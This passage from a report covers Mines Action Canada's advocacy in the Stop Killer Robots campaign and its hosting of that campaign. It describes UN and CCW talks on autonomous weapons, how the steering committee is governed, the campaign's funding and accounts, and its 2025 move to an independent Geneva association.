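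In 2015, MAC also made a newer argument, warning in another memorandum that autonomous weapons could make the public distrust robots in general and so deprive people of the benefits of robotics. This was an appeal to governments that cared more about their technology industries than about disarmament. It was also speculative: in its public post about the memorandum, MAC asked readers whether killer robots would make them less likely to want other robots in their lives.

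In his closing statement at that meeting, Hannon said some delegates had underestimated the training, experience and morality that soldiers bring to a decision, and that no algorithm could replicate these. He asked for a Group of Governmental Experts, a more formal body than the expert meetings held until then. According to Martin, the group began work on the subject in 2016. MAC contributed to the effort, but the whole campaign had asked for the group, so MAC can't claim its creation as its own achievement.

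In October 2023, Hunt and her colleague Gillian Flude went to the First Committee in New York to lobby for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. They joined many other members of the campaign there, under the slogan "Vote Against the Machine". Hunt returned in 2024 to press for a second resolution, which would set up talks in New York in May 2025 on matters that the CCW had neglected, such as ethics and human rights. Canada voted for the 2023 resolution, as MAC wanted, but it had already joined a similar statement by states the year before, and a very large majority of states voted the same way.

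### From a ban to a treaty in two parts

By the time of these votes, the campaign had changed its demand. In 2013 it wanted a pre-emptive ban on all fully autonomous weapons. It now wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons systems, chiefly those that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target people. The treaty would regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate.

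This approach eases the worry, raised in London, that a ban would seem to approve of everything outside it. Under a two-part treaty, states can allow a ship's missile defences under conditions, rather than banning them or leaving them unregulated. Diplomats had also moved in this direction. By 2024, Canada could describe prohibition combined with regulation as the approach that states had largely discussed in Geneva.

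The word "pre-emptive" had meanwhile become hard to defend, because campaigners cannot ask governments to act before a weapon exists if it may already be in use. Martin writes that militaries have arguably already used AI targeting or weapons with very limited human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran.

The change did involve a concession. In 2015 Michael Binnington, a research associate at MAC, warned on its blog that a purely legal test might approve killer robots where there are no civilians, such as in outer space, and that this precedent would make their full use hard to stop. Regulation accepts some autonomy of this kind in return for limits. Whether that is a good compromise depends on how strictly states enforce the limits.

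MAC has been slow to adopt the new language. Its report for the two years to March 2025 still describes Stop Killer Robots as calling for "a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons". MAC probably didn't update the description, since the same report quotes the campaign on building foundations for treaty negotiations.

### The opponents and the state of the talks

Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring project, found that by April 2025, 129 of 195 countries favoured a legally binding instrument, 12 opposed one and 54 were undecided (*The Political Landscape*, 2025). Stop Killer Robots (2024) found that most of the states that sent their views to the UN Secretary-General that year acknowledged concerns about autonomous weapons.

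Opponents of a ban include Russia and the United States, two of the leading developers of military AI. They argue that the law of armed conflict already applies to these weapons. Throughout the 2015 talks, Binnington also heard the objection that nobody knows how the technology will develop and that an early ban might deprive the world of something useful. He replied that the treaty banning chemical weapons had not prevented states from having chemical industries. His reply addresses the worry about losing civilian technology, but not the worry about losing military technology, since opponents want the weapons themselves.

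Leah West, a Carleton University professor and former Canadian officer, makes a better case for existing law in Reevely's article. She argues that anyone who gives an AI system the freedom to attack remains responsible for what it does, and that ignorance of how it works is no excuse. If courts applied that rule consistently, much of the accountability gap would close. The rule would not settle whether the machine can tell a civilian from a soldier, and West thinks current systems are not ready for areas where civilians live.

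Opponents have lost every General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons. The First Committee passed the 2023 resolution with 164 states in favour and the 2024 resolution with 161, and the full Assembly adopted a third in December 2025 with 164 in favour. But these resolutions are not binding, and a single state can block agreement in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

By the CCW Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, over 70 states had supported negotiations based on the experts' draft, known as the rolling text. Seven countries, not including Canada, formally proposed to begin negotiations, but Russia blocked this, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened outcome to American opposition as well. On 21 November the conference agreed to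 two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate".

A majority of CCW members could still start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained before the conference that any member may propose a new protocol, and that if at least 65 members agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The rolling text has enough supporters on paper to reach 65, but a government that backs a draft in consensus talks may not want a conference that the major military powers oppose. Canada's position would matter more under this procedure because each government that agreed would count towards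 the 65.

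## Governing and hosting the campaign, 2013 to 2025

For its first twelve years the campaign did not operate as a legal entity, so it needed another organization to hold its money and sign its contracts. MAC did this from 2018 to 2025. From the beginning, it also sat on the steering committee, the group of member organizations that governs the campaign.

### What the steering committee decides

The committee agreed on its rules at the time of the London launch and has revised them since. Under Stop Killer Robots' *Terms of Reference* (2018), the committee appoints its own members, sets strategy, approves the budget, oversees the staff and decides which NGOs may join the campaign. It also approves any document issued in the campaign's name. Later annual reports include small grants to member organizations among its responsibilities. NGOs pay no fee to join. Companies, think tanks and politicians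 can endorse the campaign's demands but cannot become members.

The committee tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a simple majority of the members present is enough, so one organization cannot block a decision as one state can in the CCW. When the committee decides by email, it counts silence as agreement. Members serve unpaid. The committee can ask an organization to step down if it stops attending meetings or answering messages.

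The committee's workload grew. In 2018 it met by telephone every six weeks and hoped to meet in person twice a year. By September 2023, when Stop Killer Robots (2023) advertised for up to three new committee members, it met online every month and held an annual retreat. Each organization also had to serve on a finance, personnel or diversity subcommittee and to campaign internationally. Large organizations like Amnesty International can spare staff for this more easily than MAC can.

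### Arrivals and departures

| Organization | Joined the committee | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, MAC, PAX (formerly IKV Pax Christi) | October 2012 | Still members in 2026 |
| Nobel Women's Initiative | October 2012 | December 2020 |
| Pugwash | October 2012 | August 2021 |
| Association for Aid and Relief Japan, Women's International League for Peace and Freedom | By April 2013 | 2024 |
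| Amnesty International, SEHLAC | Between April 2013 and October 2018 | Still members in 2026 |
| Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, Protection | 2024 | Still members in 2026 |
| Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International, Soka Gakkai International | By October 2026 | Still members in 2026 |

The committee had nine members at the launch. Amnesty International and SEHLAC, a Latin American network of NGOs, had joined by October 2018, when Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018) listed eleven. Two founders then left within a year of each other, which brought the committee back to nine. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* records the departure of the Nobel Women's Initiative and its *Annual Report 2021* records that of Pugwash, but neither gives a reason.

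The committee still had nine members in 2025, but two were new. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* dates this change to 2024. The new members were the Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, a Nigerian youth organization, and Protection, a disarmament NGO based in Egypt and France. The committee had wanted more members from Africa and the Middle East since at least 2018, but had none based in either region until these two joined.

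Five of the nine organizations on the 2013 committee were still on it in 2025, and all five were among the seven founders. MAC's long service was therefore fairly typical for a founder, but its work as host set it apart.

### The coordinators

Until 2018 the campaign had no staff of its own. Mary Wareham ran it as coordinator while employed by Human Rights Watch, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021). In June 2018 the campaign hired a project officer, Isabelle Jones, who worked from MAC in Ottawa and handled finance, administration and logistics. In January 2019 it added a media manager in Geneva and a consultant in San Francisco who approached technology workers. By March 2022 the team had eight people.

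In March 2021 Wareham handed over to Richard Moyes of Article 36. MAC was the campaign's fiscal sponsor before and after this change, although Wareham called it a new "hosting and coordination arrangement", which could suggest that MAC's role began then. The new arrangement transferred the work Human Rights Watch had been doing, which the campaign had also described as hosting.

Wareham had been the campaign's main representative for eight years. Under Moyes, the managers for outreach, government relations and media took on more of the leadership and spoke for the campaign themselves. Stop Killer Robots called this approach "one voice, many faces" and thought it better suited to a coalition.

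After Moyes stepped down in January 2024, members of the steering committee coordinated the staff themselves for a year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023*. Nicole van Rooijen, who had spent over a decade at the International Committee of the Red Cross, became executive director in January 2025. By then the committee also had a chair, Maria Pia Devoto, although in 2018 its members had shown "little interest" in having one. Wareham and Moyes had both come from organizations on the committee, so until van Rooijen's appointment a member of the governing body also ran the campaign from day to day.

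### How the money reached the campaign

A fiscal sponsor is a registered organization that receives and manages money for a project that is not a legal entity. The sponsor can hold a bank account, sign agreements and hire staff. In October 2018 the steering committee saw no compelling need to register the campaign, because it expected the process to be "cumbersome and time-consuming". MAC was already a registered non-profit corporation in Canada and could start work as the fiscal sponsor immediately.

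MAC was hosting the campaign by April 2018, when the committee appointed Paul Hannon as treasurer "in recognition of the new role MAC has taken on" in receiving and paying out the campaign's funds. The campaign had little money to manage before then. Stop Killer Robots lists two foundation grants from earlier years, $25,000 from the Network for Social Change in the 2015 financial year and $25,000 from the Oak Foundation in 2017.

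The sums became much larger when a group of anonymous private donors in Geneva decided to support the campaign. They gave their money to the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which manages donations for people who don't want to set up their own foundation. With the committee's approval, MAC signed an agreement with the foundation that made the donations tax-exempt. The foundation then passed the money to MAC's bank account for the campaign. The money covered the campaign's 2019 budget of about 1.2 million US dollars.

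The coordinator, who worked at another organization, drew up the budget, and the committee approved it. Every payment from the account needed two signatures, one from MAC's Ottawa-based executive director and one from the coordinator. This was a sensible protection against mistakes and favouritism. MAC sent financial reports to the coordinator every month and to the committee every quarter.

Hannon was treasurer for at least three years. By September 2023, Stop Killer Robots listed MAC, rather than a person, as treasurer. MAC also managed the campaign's human resources. Jones is the only employee known to have been based at MAC, and the annual reports do not specify which organization legally employed the staff in Europe.

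Human Rights Watch, which is tax-exempt in the United States, separately sponsored the campaign's charitable giving programme there. The programme was a minor source of income, with online donations of US$670 in the year to March 2021.

### What the money paid for

In the year to March 2021, the campaign spent US$1,117,869. The largest share, $428,660, supported campaigning in individual countries and regions, mostly through small grants. Staff cost $380,578, and media and communications cost $166,254. Spending on international meetings fell from $314,485 to $21,680 because of the pandemic.

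The coalition grew from 68 member organizations in January 2017, before the grant programme began, to 100 at the end of 2018. Stop Killer Robots credits the grants with driving this growth. That is plausible, but the membership figures are harder to interpret as a result, since some groups may have joined partly because members could apply for money.

The committee also had a possible conflict of interest, because it was responsible for the grants and some of them supported its own members' work. The programme's results for 2018 and early 2019 include a regional meeting that the Association for Aid and Relief Japan organized and a seminar by the Ghanaian section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Both were ordinary campaign activities, and a coalition can hardly exclude its most active members from its funds. But it does need a rule that committee members stay out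 of decisions on their own applications, and the 2018 terms of reference do not contain one.

The grants later shrank from US$425,100 in the year to March 2021 to $309,200 two years later, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022*. In the year to March 2024 they came to $224,900. The campaign's total spending rose over the same period, so more of it must have gone to staff, research and central campaigning.

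### MAC's accounts

The campaign was much larger than its host, Mines Action Canada. The difference is easy to see in the host's accounts, which include the campaign's spending.

| | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $2,634,608 | $2,502,793 |
| Stop Killer Robots | $1,961,894 (74%) | $1,834,096 (73%) |
| Everything else | $672,714 (26%) | $668,697 (27%) |
| Personnel, within "everything else" | $214,665 | $203,006 |
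| Unrestricted net assets at year-end | $13,418 | $65,286 |

The accounts are in an unspecified currency, probably Canadian dollars, since MAC is a Canadian corporation, although the campaign's own statements for these years were in US dollars. The percentages are the same either way.

The total makes MAC look nearly four times as large as it was. Its own work cost under $700,000 a year, and its own staff a little over $200,000. The campaign's staff are almost certainly counted in the Stop Killer Robots line, because the team had already cost more than MAC's entire personnel budget in 2021.

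The percentages also do not measure how much of MAC's effort went into the campaign. A grant to an NGO in Nigeria could pass through MAC's account with a few hours of administration, while Hannon's time as treasurer and Hunt's on the steering committee may appear under MAC's personnel costs or not at all. The accounts also leave out what other members spent on the campaign from their own budgets, including the cost of Wareham's years at Human Rights Watch.

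MAC had a surplus of $261,823 in the year to March 2025, but its net assets fell by $201,919. Around $460,000 therefore left its net assets without appearing as spending, and the published summary does not explain why. MAC may have moved reserves it held for the campaign, ahead of the separation, or its auditors may have reclassified some funds.

### Benefits, risks and influence

Hosting gave MAC an officer's post in a well-known international coalition and a campaign employee at its office. It may also have brought in money for overheads. The campaign's statement for the year to March 2021 includes $120,697 of "indirect program costs", about 11% of its spending. Fiscal sponsors often charge an administration fee, but the statement doesn't show whether MAC received any of the $120,697.

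The main risk was financial. As the legal sponsor, MAC could have had to pay contracts and salaries after donors stopped giving. Its unrestricted net assets in March 2024 would have covered the campaign's spending for less than three days. Adding its reserve funds, which it had set aside for particular purposes, would have extended that to about three months. An unrelated crisis at MAC, such as the loss of a landmine grant, could also have disrupted the campaign's payments and staffing.

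Both depended on very few donors. Foundations provided over 99% of the campaign's income in the year to March 2020 and 97% the next year, nearly all of it from the anonymous group in Geneva. A private Japanese donor, United Peace International, later became a second source. Governments gave very little. Austria was the first state to contribute, with €6,500 in September 2018.

The donors' anonymity made this dependence more awkward. The campaign wants governments and companies to be accountable for their weapons, but outsiders could not check who was paying for most of its work or whether those people had an interest in the outcome. The campaign had been demanding a treaty for five years before these donors appeared, so their money did not determine its central position, and they had no seat on the committee. But a donor can influence an organization without a vote if its staff know that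 their jobs depend on the next gift. By 2024 the campaign had recognized the problem and made finding a wider range of donors and multi-year funding its priority for the following year.

The rules gave MAC no extra votes for hosting. In practice, the second signature let it hold up a payment, and its treasurer would have known more about the finances than most committee members. This probably gave MAC some influence over how the campaign spent its money. There is less reason to think it influenced policy, because Human Rights Watch and then Article 36 supplied the coordinators, who wrote the budgets and led the work with governments.

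### The move to Geneva

The campaign incorporated as an association in Switzerland in 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, but the association had no money, staff or activities throughout 2024. That probably explains why the annual report for the year to March 2024 still described the campaign as "not an independently registered entity". MAC kept hosting the campaign in the meantime.

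The new association began operating in August 2025, though the campaign had not expected it to become independent until the first quarter of 2026. RSM, a Swiss firm, took over the accounting. Geneva was an obvious choice because the CCW meets there and the landmine and cluster munition coalition is based there, as were the campaign's largest donors.

Independence also let the campaign ask for money in its own name. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* now lists the City of Geneva and the Canton of Geneva among the campaign's donors, along with the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation. The foundation still provided most of the campaign's income in 2025.

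The association's first accounts, for August to December 2025, show income of 1,199,228 Swiss francs and a surplus of 734,763. The surplus gives the campaign a reserve that MAC could not have provided from its own funds. Five months is too short to judge whether the campaign is raising more than it needs, and some of the money may have been meant for 2026.

MAC stayed on the steering committee after it stopped hosting the campaign. It was still a member in October 2026, by which time the committee had grown to twelve organizations, the most it had considered practical in 2018. On its website, the campaign credits Human Rights Watch with coordinating it from 2012 to 2021, but its entry for MAC mentions landmines and cluster munitions and leaves out MAC's seven years as host.
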